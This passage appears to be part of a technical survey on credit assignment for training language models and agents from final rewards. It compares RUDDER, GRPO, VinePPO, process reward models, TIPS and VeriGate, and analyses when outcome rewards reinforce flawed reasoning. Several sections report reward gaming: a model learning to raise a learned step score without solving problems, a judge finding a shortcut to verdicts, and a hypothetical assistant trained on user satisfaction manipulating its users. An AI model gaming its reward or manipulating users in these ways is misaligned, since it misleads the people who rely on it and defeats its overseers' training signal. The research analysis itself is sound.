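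Redistribution is easier in these tests than it would be in most real tasks. The experimenters take an environment that has a reward for every step, hide those rewards, and show the agent their sum at the end. The score is therefore an exact sum, with no rater error. In many of the tasks, the reward also depends mainly on how fast the robot moves forward, so the steps of a good run are all about equally good. That probably helps explain why uniform redistribution, which treats all steps of an episode alike, was the best method for a while. The tests don't show how well the methods would work with a pass-or-fail verdict, or on a task where two steps out of 300 decide the outcome.

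### Redistributing credit within a chain of reasoning

*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) applies RUDDER's idea to language models. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the usual way to train models on final answers, spreads the credit for an answer evenly over the whole text. *RREDCoT* instead cuts the model's reasoning into segments and gives each one a share of the credit.

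To find each segment's share of the score, the method calculates the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, and to a known correct solution, after each segment. A segment that raises these probabilities gets more credit. The model itself makes the predictions, so the method needs no LSTM. It also generates no extra text, so it takes much less compute than restarting the model many times from each segment to see how often it succeeds.

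The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 500 steps with each method. The table shows the share of correct answers on five sets of mathematics problems.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.2% | 42.9% | 26.7% | 90.6% | 78.1% |
| GRPO | 85.0% | 60.0% | 44.2% | 91.5% | 80.4% |
| RREDCoT | 90.8% | 58.3% | 47.5% | 93.5% | 82.3% |

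RREDCoT did better than GRPO on four of the five sets, but it used 1.5 to 2 times as much computation. The gains are small enough that a longer GRPO run might have closed some of the gap. The method also needs a worked solution to each problem, or at least some hint of the intermediate steps. A smaller experiment used the model's own answers instead, and the resulting model did better than published GRPO-trained models on three sets of problems and worse on two.

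The main experiment also departs from the theory. Ielanskyi and colleagues note that the shares must add up to 1 to preserve the return, but they divide the shares by the sum of their absolute values, which makes them add up to 1 only if no share is negative. Shares of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 stay as they are under this rule and add up to 0.6, so an answer with a detour in it gets less total credit than an equally correct one without. Penalizing detours may be sensible, but it is a different objective from preserving the return.

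### Credit for steps that only go along with success

A step can earn credit without contributing to success. Suppose an agent's stored episodes come from an early version that usually failed and a later version that usually succeeds, and only the later version reads customer reviews before ordering. Reading reviews then predicts success, so a forecast of the episode's score rises at that step, and the step gets credit even if the reviews never change what the agent orders. The agent would discover this only if it ordered without reading the reviews and still succeeded.

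A method can also credit an action for a result that was due to luck. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, describe a task in which the first action leads to one of two branches. On the "skill" branch, the last action decides whether the agent scores 1 or 0, while on the "luck" branch a coin toss decides, whatever the agent does. The last action on the luck branch therefore deserves no credit, but RUDDER and most of the other methods they tested gave it some.

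They also fault these methods for not giving the first action more credit when it leads to the skill branch. That criticism is more debatable. An agent that acts at random averages 0.5 on either branch, so its first action doesn't affect its average score until it has learned what to do at the end.

Li and colleagues replace a random group of actions in a finished episode with new ones from the same policy and simulate what would have happened. As long as the simulation stays on the original path, it reuses the original chance events, so that luck cancels out in the comparison. An action's credit is its average effect over many such groups, known as its Shapley value. They prove that these credits preserve the best policy.

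On a 100-step version of the task without noise, several older methods did as well or better. With noisy rewards, the new method beat all of them and needed at most a quarter as many episodes, which outweighed the one extra simulation per episode. On a chain of correct choices with tempting shortcuts, every older method failed once the chain reached 15 steps. The new method handled longer chains, but with 16 simulations per episode it no longer saved computation overall. All these environments are tiny. The approach also requires a simulator that can continue from an altered state, whereas an agent that has sent a real email can't rerun the episode without it.

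Even when causal credit is computed exactly, it depends on which alternative behavior the agent's actions are compared with. In a small maze where an agent must fetch a key and unlock a door, Li and colleagues found that all 13 steps of the best route get similar credit when compared with acting at random. The steps after the door get almost none if the comparison is instead with an agent that already knows the shortest path but ignores walls.

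*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) takes a simpler precaution and credits only a few marked steps, which leaves fewer places for accidental credit to land.

### New behaviour and changed goals

A reward model learns from past episodes, but a good agent soon does things that those episodes don't contain. Suppose the lunch agent finds a quicker route through the site's search box, which appeared only in failed runs in the training data. The forecast drops to 0.2, the order succeeds, and the correction adds 0.8 at the end. The total reward is still right, so the agent's goal is unchanged, but most of the reward again comes at the end and the useful step gets a negative reward. To reduce such errors, RUDDER trains the LSTM more often on episodes whose returns it predicted poorly. Ren and colleagues still consider forecasting the return over long episodes a hard problem, and note that RUDDER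 needs fresh episodes from the current policy. *Align-RUDDER* (2020) reduces the need for exploration by learning the redistribution from a few demonstrations.

Methods that fit step rewards directly have no correction at the end, so their errors can change which policy looks best. With the table's estimates for A, B and C, uniform redistribution gives the untried episode CCC an estimated value of 1.60 and ABB 1.47. The true values are 1.5 and 1.6. An agent that follows these estimates runs CCC, and repeating it lowers its estimate only to 1.50, which is still above the estimate for ABB, so the agent never switches. With subsets of two steps, the same repetition also lowers the estimate for CCC to 1.50, but the estimate for ABB is then 1.55, so the agent tries it.

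Lin and colleagues prove that errors in the learned $Q$-values don't change the best policy if each error depends only on the state, because it then shifts the values of all actions in that state equally. Diaster meets this condition to the extent that its networks fit the scores.

RUDDER can also go wrong if the agent judges each action only by its immediate reward. Doing so is what makes a perfect redistribution so fast to learn from, but it is risky when the forecast is faulty. Suppose the forecast rises by 0.5 whenever the agent scrolls, and the correction takes the 0.5 away at the end. An agent that maximises the sum of the rewards gains nothing by scrolling, but one that looks only at immediate rewards will scroll as much as it can. *Align-RUDDER* describes a fix, which is to add an estimate of the remaining future reward to the immediate one. The agent then has to learn about delayed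 rewards again, though there should be less left to learn.

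## How do language models get step credit from final answers?

When a language model solves a mathematics problem, each token it writes is an action, and the state is the question plus everything written so far. A program compares the final answer with the known one and returns 1 or 0. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), most training methods apply this single score to the whole response instead of passing reward back one step at a time.

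Unlike a robot, a language model can easily attempt the same problem many times and restart from any point in an answer by reading the partial text back in.

### Comparing answers to the same question

PPO trains a value network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the final score from every point in the answer. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which drops the value network and compares answers with each other.

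1. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question.
2. A checker or reward model gives each answer a score $r_i$.
3. The advantage of each answer is its distance from the group average, in standard deviations: $\hat A_i = (r_i - \text{mean}(r)) / \text{std}(r)$.
4. Every token in the answer gets this advantage. Training makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative ones less likely, with a limit on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model.

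If three of eight answers are correct, the average score is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so every token in a correct answer gets a credit of 1.29 and every token in a wrong answer gets −0.77. Correct answers get more credit when they are rarer. If only one of the eight is correct, its tokens each get 2.65 and those in the wrong answers get −0.38.

A wrong step in a correct answer gets the same 1.29 as the other steps, and a good step in a wrong answer gets −0.77. As with REINFORCE, the method relies on useful steps appearing more often in correct answers. The original version also averages over the tokens in each answer, so a token in a 1,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 100-token answer. Long wrong answers therefore get a smaller penalty per token than short ones.

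If all eight answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the question from that group. When each answer is correct with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers has probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$ of all scoring the same. For a hard question with $p = 0.01$, this happens in 92% of groups of eight and 53% of groups of 64, the size that *DeepSeekMath* used.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) measured the share of training questions for which a model produced only wrong answers. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the share was 41.7% on the MATH data set and 79.2% on the harder DAPO-MATH. One pass of GRPO through the data reduced these shares only to 39.3% and 77.5%. The drift penalty still acts on groups of all-wrong answers, so the model may unlearn something from them.

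### Restarting from the middle of an answer

Giving every token equal credit is wasteful because most steps barely change the chance of success. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) found this in *VinePPO* by restarting models from points within their own answers. They also found that PPO's value networks, which are meant to identify the steps that matter, ranked alternative steps barely better than chance. That may explain why GRPO loses so little by leaving the value network out.

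Their method, VinePPO, keeps PPO but replaces the value network with restarts. At each step boundary, the model writes $K$ continuations, and the share that reach the right answer is the estimated value:

$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k), \qquad \hat A_t = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t).$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the $k$th continuation. The second formula applies to steps before the final one, since these have no immediate reward. If two of eight continuations starting before a step succeed, and six of eight starting after it succeed, the step's advantage is $6/8 - 2/8 = 0.5$, and all of its tokens get this credit.

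The estimates are correct on average for any $K$, but they are noisy. If the true chance of success is 50% and $K = 8$, a step that doesn't change that chance typically gets an advantage of about 0.25, positive or negative. This noise averages out over many answers. The estimates also take a lot of compute. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) notes that the number of extra continuations grows with $K$ times the number of points valued. A 20-step answer with eight continuations per step needs 160 extra continuations.

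Kazemnejad and colleagues tested VinePPO on two models, with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, and two sets of mathematics problems. Every method trained on 64 answers per question, not counting VinePPO's extra continuations, and VinePPO used the settings they had tuned for PPO. VinePPO achieved higher final accuracy than PPO, GRPO and the other baselines. Its training rounds were generally slower, but it needed fewer of them and as little as a third of the total time to match the baselines' best results.

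Agents that act in the world can't restart so easily. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to steps by comparing runs, and reduces this credit when later events explain most of the difference in results. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) instead gets step credit from a separate model that judges each step.

### Turning restarts into a step-scoring model

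*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses restarts to label steps in advance, then trains a process reward model on the labels, which can score new answers without further restarts. The paper labelled about 440,000 solutions, with eight continuations from each step. A "soft" label is the share of continuations that succeed, while a "hard" label is 1 if any of them does. The model was trained on hard labels, which were simpler to use and gave similar results.

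Hard labels don't distinguish a correct step from a wrong one the model can still recover from. For example, the model might reach the right answer 10% of the time after a wrong step, and 30% of the time after a correct step on a difficult problem.

| Continuations | Wrong step labelled good | Correct step labelled bad |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 24% |
| 8 | 57% | 6% |
| 64 | 99.9% | Almost never |

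Using more continuations reduces one kind of labeling error but increases the other. In a hand check of 160 steps, hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more. The check used only easy, grade-school problems, and a 70-billion-parameter model wrote the continuations. The training labels came from a 7-billion-parameter model and also covered competition problems, so they may be less accurate.

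The step scores nonetheless improved final accuracy. The table shows results for Mistral-7B on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH).

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| PPO with a learned score for the whole answer | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| PPO with Math-Shepherd's step scores | 84.1% | 33.0% |

Using step scores instead of whole-answer scores added 2.3 and 1.7 points. Learned models produced both kinds of score, so the experiment doesn't compare step scores with a direct check of the final answer.

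ProcessBench tests a different skill, judging steps. A model has to identify the first wrong step in a solution or say that there is none. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* reports an F1 score of 28.9 out of 100 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels. The same base model scored 56.5 when trained on human step labels.

### Why progress is a safer reward than promise

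A soft label is a $Q$-value, which measures how likely the model is to succeed after taking a step. The advantage measures how much the step changed that likelihood. Jia and colleagues prove that the difference between the two matters when training adds up step rewards.

Suppose a model first picks a method and then carries it out carefully or carelessly. The chances of a correct answer are as follows.

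| Method | Careful | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 1 | 0 |
| Trial and error | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The best plan is careful substitution. But suppose the step values come from a policy that chooses substitution and is always careless. This policy never succeeds with substitution, but would succeed half the time with trial and error.

| Plan | Sum of $Q$-values | Sum of advantages | True chance |
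|---|---|---|---|
| Careful substitution | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Careful trial and error | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 | 2/3 |

A model trained on the $Q$-values chooses trial and error and loses a third of its possible reward. The $Q$-values count the first step's value twice, once when the model takes that step and again in the second step's value, while the advantages count only what each step adds.

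The advantages of any policy $\mu$, even a poor one, can be used as step credit. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected true return of policy $\pi$, the expected sum of $\mu$'s advantages over the steps $\pi$ takes is $J(\pi) - J(\mu)$. Since $J(\mu)$ is the same for every $\pi$, the best policy doesn't change. If the estimated advantages have a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$, training on them lowers the expected return by at most about $2H\sqrt{C_{\text{sa}}\,\varepsilon}$, where $C_{\text{sa}}$ describes how well the data used to estimate the advantages cover the steps of every policy.

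Jia and colleagues therefore consider $Q$-values theoretically unsound as step rewards, and mention Math-Shepherd as a method that uses them. Math-Shepherd's gains show that $Q$-values can still work in practice. The problem also arises only when a method adds up the step scores. Math-Shepherd doesn't add them up when it ranks finished answers, for example, but uses the lowest step score in each one.

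*Rewarding Progress* (2024) implements the safer option. It defines a step's reward as the change in the success rate of a second policy, called the prover, and trains a model to predict this change. The predictions serve as rewards and also guide the search for a good solution.

Any prover preserves the best policy, but some are useless for assigning credit to steps. A prover that never succeeds from an unfinished answer gives no credit until the correct final answer appears. A perfect prover can recover from any mistake if it has room to write "that was wrong" and start again, so it gives no blame until the final answer is wrong. In both cases, the model receives only a reward for the final answer. A useful prover has to succeed from some unfinished answers and fail from others.

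### Learning step scores without restarts

A simpler approach is to label every step with the verdict on the whole answer. *FreePRM* (2025) does this, but lets the model assign some probability to a third "buffer" category when a step's label looks doubtful. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) treats the answer as a bag in multiple-instance learning and assigns credit through its weakest step, which fits the all-success rule better.

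*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) obtains step scores from the way it represents the outcome reward. It fine-tunes a language model $\pi_\theta$ so that the reward for an answer $y$ is the log of how much likelier the answer is under $\pi_\theta$ than under a fixed reference model. This ratio splits into one term per token:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

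Training needs only labels for whole answers. Each token contributes the log of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model. A step's score, called an implicit process reward, is the sum of these logs over its tokens. If the trained model makes a step twice as likely as the reference model does, the step scores $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

The running total of these scores after any step equals the log of the average of $e^{\text{reward}}$ over all the ways the reference model might continue. Each step's score is therefore the change in a kind of forecast, as in RUDDER, though a good forecast of the verdict need not identify which steps are valid.

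The method beat its baselines at choosing correct answers on MATH, and adding Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no further improvement. Those labels are noisy, so better ones might still help. In a later test with other training data, implicit rewards were poor at locating errors. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on 197,000 verdicts scored 41.5 on ProcessBench, while the same model scored 63.8 with no extra training when asked to check each step.

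### A judge that gets rewards only for its verdicts

The same paper, *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, proposes TIPS (thinking-induced process supervision), which trains such a judge to check steps more carefully.

1. The judge reads a question and a proposed solution, and writes out its reasoning.
2. It labels each step valid or invalid, then gives a verdict on the whole solution.
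3. It receives a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. The step labels don't affect the reward.
4. GRPO gives the resulting advantage to everything the judge wrote, including the step labels.

A judge that checks the steps well is more likely to reach the right verdict, so training on verdicts should also favour careful checking. The training used only 3,200 solutions with known verdicts. ProcessBench was the test of step judging. To test final accuracy, each judge chose one of eight answers from another model, and the results were averaged over five sets of problems.

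| Method | Step judging (F1) | Accuracy of chosen answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | n/a | 67.8% |
| Implicit process rewards, 197,000 verdicts | 41.5 | 68.8% |
| SCAN, trained on labels from restarts | 61.7 | 69.2% |
| Instruct model, untrained | 63.8 | 71.6% |
| Instruct model, after TIPS | 77.7 | 72.8% |
| Thinking model, untrained | 60.3 | 72.8% |
| Thinking model, after TIPS | 85.2 | 73.3% |
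| Perfect choice | n/a | 78.1% |

All the judges are versions of Qwen3-4B. The thinking version, which writes longer reasoning, improved by 24.9 points at judging steps but only 0.5 points at choosing answers. It was already much better at identifying correct answers than at locating errors. After training, it judged steps better than GPT-5.4-Instruct (79.4) and Claude-4.7-Opus (79.3), but not o1-mini (87.9). Gains were smaller on agent tasks, where a bad outcome often doesn't trace back to one invalid step.

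The researchers support TIPS with a bound from information theory:

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R).$$

The left side is how much information the judge's written reasoning $Z$ gives about the true step labels $Y$, beyond its first impression $R$. The right side is the judge's uncertainty about the correct verdict $D$ before reasoning, minus both a term for its error rate $P_e$ and any uncertainty that would remain even given every step label. With 1 bit of initial uncertainty, a 10% error rate and 0.1 bits of remaining uncertainty, the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the step labels.

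The bound can't exceed one bit, because a verdict carries at most one bit. Locating the first error in a ten-step solution, or ruling one out, can take about 3.5 bits. The bound therefore can't explain most of the improvement, which must depend on the model's existing ability to check solutions.

The experiments fit this explanation. Training raised the instruct model's step-judging score by 13.9 points when it reasoned before giving labels, but by only 0.7 when it had to label without reasoning first. With an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, verdicts improved quickly, but step judging peaked early and then got worse, apparently because the model had found a shortcut to the verdict. A version already trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 improved at both verdicts and step judging.

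### Errors that later steps repair

A solution can contain a mistake, correct it and still be sound at the end. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, build this into the scoring model. At any point, the reasoning is either good or contains an unresolved error. For each step, the model predicts a break probability $\alpha_t$, that the step spoils good reasoning, and a repair probability $\beta_t$, that it fixes an earlier error. The chance that the reasoning is good after step $t$ is

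$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t, \qquad p_0 = 1.$$

| Step | Break | Repair | Chance that reasoning is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sets up the equation | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 2. Drops a minus sign | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 3. Notices and corrects it | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.74 |

If repair were impossible, the final chance would be 0.16, the product of the three chances of not breaking the reasoning, as under the all-success rule.

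Training fits the last probability to whether the final answer is correct and passes this signal back through the chain. The signal is weaker when later steps can repair an earlier mistake. In the example, the last probability would be 0.9 if the reasoning were good after step 2 and 0.7 if it weren't. The difference is only 0.2, so whether the final answer is correct gives little information about the mistake in step 2.

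Gan and colleagues train this method on verdicts and 20% of the human step labels in PRM800K, a public data set, whereas TIPS is trained on verdicts alone. Their tests, with Qwen3-4B as the scoring model, show what each source contributes. In the beam search column, the scoring model repeatedly picks the four most promising partial solutions to continue.

| Training labels | Choosing finished answers | Beam search | Step judging (ProcessBench) |
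|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 72.0% | 59.7% | 58.3 |
| Verdicts only | 74.2% | 69.5% | 56.2 |
| Both | 74.4% | 72.2% | 65.8 |
| Both, without repair | 73.6% | 68.9% | 64.5 |

Step labels barely help with choosing finished answers once verdicts are available, but they improve step judging by 9.6 points. The combined model is less accurate on ProcessBench than a judge trained with TIPS, but it uses much less compute because it scores every step in one pass, whereas the instruct judge writes about 1,800 tokens per solution.

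### Step scores as a fallback

A learned step score is risky as a training reward because the model may learn to raise the score instead of solving problems. VeriGate therefore uses step scores, supplied by a process reward model, only when every answer in a group is wrong and the final check provides no signal. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training proceeds exactly as in GRPO. Step scores also stay off when every answer is right.

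In that case, VeriGate gives each step the sum of its own score and those of all later steps, $c_{i,j} = \sum_{k \ge j} r_{i,k}$. It then subtracts the average of these sums over the group and divides by their standard deviation. A step thus gets credit for making good later steps possible.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that shifting or rescaling all the sums for a question equally leaves the credit unchanged, which blocks one way of gaming the scorer. The proof doesn't cover a model that learns a style that raises every step score equally, because the sums for early steps in long answers then rise the most. Scores between 0 and 1 create a similar bias even without gaming. For example, four equally good steps that score 0.5 each have sums of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, so the first gets the most credit.

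The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answers (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Final answers (Dr. GRPO, a corrected version) | 26.6% |
| One overall score from the process reward model | 10.0% |
| The same overall score, as a fallback only | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step credit, always on | 21.7% |
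| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Most of the benefit comes from restricting when the process reward model can influence training. Without that restriction, the overall score it gave rose during training while the share of correct answers stayed almost flat. VeriGate leads Dr. GRPO, which uses no step scores, by only 1.2 points.

Agrawal and colleagues report average improvements over GRPO of about 20% for this model and 12% for one with 7 billion parameters. These figures match the averages of the relative gains on each set of problems. In absolute terms, the average gains are 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. The larger model's relative gain of about 50% on the AIME competition is a rise from 6.7% to 10%, or one more problem solved out of 30.

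Gan and colleagues use the same fallback rule to train a model with their own step scores. The trained model averaged 65.4% on six problem sets, compared with 63.0% for GRPO and 63.3% with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a widely used process reward model, as the fallback. With a scorer trained only on the human step labels, the model averaged 59.0%, slightly below its 59.2% before training. The whole gain over GRPO comes from AIME, where accuracy rose from 23.3% to 38.9%. On the other five sets, GRPO averaged 70.9% and the new method averaged 70.7%.

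## Does rewarding correct answers reinforce flawed reasoning?

Rewarding correct answers can reinforce flawed reasoning because training on final answers favours whatever does better than the model's average attempt. A flawed step therefore becomes more common if attempts containing it succeed more often than average, even if sound reasoning succeeds more often still.

### When a flaw gains

Suppose a model has several approaches to a question. It uses approach $i$ with probability $p_i$, and that approach gives the right answer with probability $s_i$, so the average success rate is $\bar s = \sum_i p_i s_i$. Because GRPO measures each score against the group average, the average credit for approach $i$ in a large group is

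$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A \mid i] = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sqrt{\bar s\,(1-\bar s)}}.$$

The denominator is the same for every approach, so the credit is positive exactly when $s_i$ is above $\bar s$. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, compare this to natural selection, in which a type spreads when it is fitter than the population average. The simplest equation for such selection is $\dot p_i = p_i\,(s_i - \bar s)$.

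Suppose 20% of attempts reason soundly and succeed 90% of the time, 50% use a flawed shortcut and succeed 50% of the time, and 30% always fail. The average success rate is $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 43\%$. The shortcut's success rate is 7 points above this average, so training reinforces it. The table follows the simple equation, where $t$ is the amount of training.

| | Sound | Shortcut | Always fails | Average success | Flawed share of correct answers |
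|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t = 0$ | 20% | 50% | 30% | 43% | 58% |
| $t = 0.7$ | 27% | 51% | 22% | 50% | 51% |
| $t = 5$ | 74% | 25% | 1% | 79% | 16% |
| $t = 10$ | 96% | 4% | 0% | 88% | 2% |

Once the average success rate passes 50%, the shortcut does worse than average and starts to become less common. It never becomes much more common here, because sound reasoning grows faster. The share of correct answers reached through flawed reasoning falls from the beginning, even while the shortcut is becoming more common.

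Real training can be much slower. *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and Zou, 2025) analyses ordinary gradient updates, in which a rare approach also gets few updates. The model converges quickly on the best approach if no other approach beats the initial average, but progress can stall if the runner-up beats it too, as the shortcut does here. The paper's bound on the length of the stall grows faster than exponentially as the best approach becomes rarer, so a training run may well end before the shortcut starts to become less common.

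### The argument that sound reasoning wins

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, make the optimistic case. (Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, is the usual name for training on answers that a program can check.) They sort attempts into sound and flawed. If a share $p_c$ of attempts is sound, sound attempts succeed with probability $\alpha$ and flawed ones with probability $\beta$, the average credits are

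$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{flawed: } \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. Sound reasoning gains whenever $\alpha > \beta$, however rare it is. Wen and colleagues think this usually holds, because pretraining gives a model strong logical habits.

The theorem is consistent with the example, where $\alpha$ is 90% and $\beta$ is $0.25/0.8$, or 31%. Flawed attempts therefore become less likely as a group, but the shortcut becomes more likely, as probability shifts to it from the attempts that always fail.

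The stronger claim, that the share of sound reasoning keeps rising, requires more than $\alpha > \beta$ at the start. Wen and colleagues expect $\beta$ to fall during training, but in the example it rises from 31% to nearly 50%, because the attempts that always fail disappear first. This rise is harmless as long as every flaw succeeds less often than sound reasoning. But suppose 30% of attempts are sound and succeed 60% of the time, 10% recall a memorised answer and succeed 80% of the time, and the rest fail. At first $\beta$ is 11% and the share of sound reasoning rises. The share of recall grows faster, though, and once the average success rate across all attempts passes 60%, the share of sound reasoning starts to fall. So $\alpha$ has to exceed the success rate of every flaw, not just their average. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training could reinforce a bias that happens to give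 right answers.

### When the flaw persists

If a flaw succeeds exactly as often as sound reasoning, training favors neither. If the shortcut in the first example had a 90% success rate, both approaches would displace the failures, and the model would use the shortcut in about 71% of its attempts. Chance may then determine which one the model settles on. In simulations in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026), strategies under GRPO drifted at random until one took over, typically after about 4,700 steps with batches of 16. With batches of 64, none had taken over after 5,000 steps.

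Sound reasoning can also be too rare to benefit from the reward. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that a correct approach can't recover once the model almost never samples it. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real training. Correct answers had better reasoning on questions the model had often solved from the start. Their reasoning improved early in training on questions the model could learn, but stayed poor on many of the others.

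Adding options to multiple-choice questions makes lucky guesses less likely (*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, 2026). With four options, training reinforces random guessing until average accuracy passes 25%, compared with 10% for ten options.

### The 2022 comparison

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision on a language task. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems. For process supervision, the model imitated solutions written by people. For outcome supervision, it started from five worked examples and trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer. The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step. For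 the second measure, human annotators checked 200 solutions per model.

| Training | How the model chose among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning behind correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions, then final answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Final answers | Scorer trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
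| Human solutions | Scorer trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Scorer trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training resulted in nearly the same number of wrong answers, but training on final answers resulted in considerably more flawed reasoning. In one solution, the model multiplied by 2 because "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the right number of face masks.

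The study doesn't show that outcome training damages reasoning, though it is often taken as proof of this. The researchers didn't measure flawed reasoning in the model before outcome training, so the 19.8% could be an improvement. The only direct before-and-after comparison is for the model trained on human solutions and then on final answers. Its rate of flawed reasoning rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, which isn't statistically significant. The annotators also disagreed a lot. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both annotators had to find an error and 31.7% if one was enough.

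Uesato and colleagues expect outcomes to be a better guide to reasoning in mathematics than in other domains. For example, an assistant trained on user satisfaction could score above average by manipulating its users.

### How common are flaws behind correct answers?

Later studies find flaws in a substantial share of correct answers, but they count different things.

| Study | Solutions | What counts as a flaw | Share of correct answers |
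|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Grade-school problems, one base model | A wrong step | 3–20% |
| Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO* | Harder mathematics, three models | Any logically invalid step | 20–40% |
| Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* | 32 selected questions, four models | Any of six kinds of error | 14–48% |
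| Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* | Science and mathematics, contest level and above, eleven models | A shortcut in place of the intended derivation | 8–44% |

Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions that a smaller model had answered correctly only through bad reasoning. Stronger models also reached some of their correct answers through bad reasoning, from 4 of 29 for GPT-5 to 12 of 25 for o4-mini. Because of how the questions were chosen, these rates don't measure how common the problem is in general.

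They also sorted the smaller model's errors by hand. The most common error, with 34 cases, was skipping a condition, such as dividing by $x$ without checking that it isn't zero. In 22 cases, an invalid method gave the right number by coincidence, as when cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4. Another 21 were "miracle steps", in which a confused derivation jumps to the right result.

Many miracle steps probably come from memory. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the questions with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the questions with other flaws. This is only a correlation, but recalling an answer is the kind of flaw that can succeed more often than deriving it.

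Ren and colleagues use a broader definition, and some of their cases aren't errors. In one, the model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimated their size, searched nearby numbers and found six primes with that product. The researchers count this as a shortcut because it avoids the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the model's check proves the answer is correct.

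### Can a model grade the reasoning?

People can't read millions of solutions, so most of these studies use language models as graders. Ding and colleagues found that many such graders are too strict and flag trivial issues such as an unsimplified fraction. Their own 20–40% figure comes from a single grader, Qwen3-32B.

Ren and colleagues checked their panel of graders against experts on 300 solutions. The panel found only 61% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed, and wrongly flagged 17% of clean solutions. These error rates don't support the paper's conclusion that all its rates are lower bounds, because the panel would overestimate how often solutions contain shortcuts whenever the true rate was below about 30%. The panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, so false alarms must be rarer there, and whether the panel overestimates or underestimates the rate probably depends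 on difficulty.

Mang and colleagues report that their grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed better with people, with an F1 score of 0.90. Cheaper graders did much worse. An existing process reward model scored about 0.38 at finding flawed solutions with correct answers, and a small model given a list of the six error types scored about 0.55.

The problem is most serious for the measure that Wen and colleagues introduced. The standard measure, Pass@K, is the chance of at least one correct answer in $K$ attempts. It rewards luck when $K$ is large. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so pure guessing would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. CoT-Pass@K counts an attempt only if a grader also approves its chain of thought, the written reasoning. If $D$ of $G$ attempts meet both conditions,

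$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}.$$

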